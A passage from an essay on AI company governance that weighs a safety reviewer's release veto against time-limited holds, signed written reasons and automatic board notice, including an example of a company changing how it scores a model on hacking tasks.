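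If each two-week delay does a tenth as much harm as losing a model, the final veto is better only when an unsafe release is more than 5.4 times as harmful as a needless block. If a stubborn chief executive accepts the objections to only one of the four unsafe models, the other three are released and that threshold falls to 1.8. A temporary hold is therefore a good choice only if the chief executive listens to objections, and a veto is most needed when they don't.

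Two other devices make it more costly not to listen, and neither gives the reviewer the last word.

| Device | What happens | Main cost | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited hold | The model waits for a fixed period | Delay to safe models | Wait for the period to end without considering the objection |
| Written reasons | Whoever overrides the veto signs an explanation of why the risk is acceptable | Some work, and a document that could appear in a lawsuit | Give reasons too vague to prove wrong |
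| Automatic notice to the board | Directors receive the objection directly from the reviewer | Directors' time, and a greater risk of leaks | Launch before the directors have read it |

Written reasons are the least burdensome safeguard, and they let the company learn from mistakes by later comparing the explanation with what the model did. But they put little pressure on a chief executive who expects nobody to read them. Automatic notice to the directors provides readers, but directors who hear of an override on the morning of the launch can do little about it unless a hold gives them time. The three safeguards work better together than any one alone, and using all three delays the schedule only by the length of the hold.

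The length of the wait should depend on how long the directors need. Two weeks is enough for a special meeting and an outside opinion. Urgent security repairs would be exempt from the wait, but the notice would still go to the board the same day. For the most dangerous models, the board could reverse the default, so that the hold continues until the directors vote to end it. A chief executive who wanted to proceed would then have to convince them.

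The notice also has to cover more than open overrides, because a chief executive who must report every override has a stronger reason to replace the reviewer or change the test instead. The company could apply the same notice and hold to dismissing a veto holder, cutting the safety team's budget, changing a threshold or amending the policy. Anthropic's charter contained a rule of this kind before the share sale. According to loops, the company had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

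In the example of the hacking tasks, the directors would then learn that the company wanted to change how it counted successes, that a finished model scored 24% under the old method and 15% under the new one, and that the head of safety disagreed with the change. They might still approve it, and it might be right, but they would have to decide knowing which model the change would allow the company to release.
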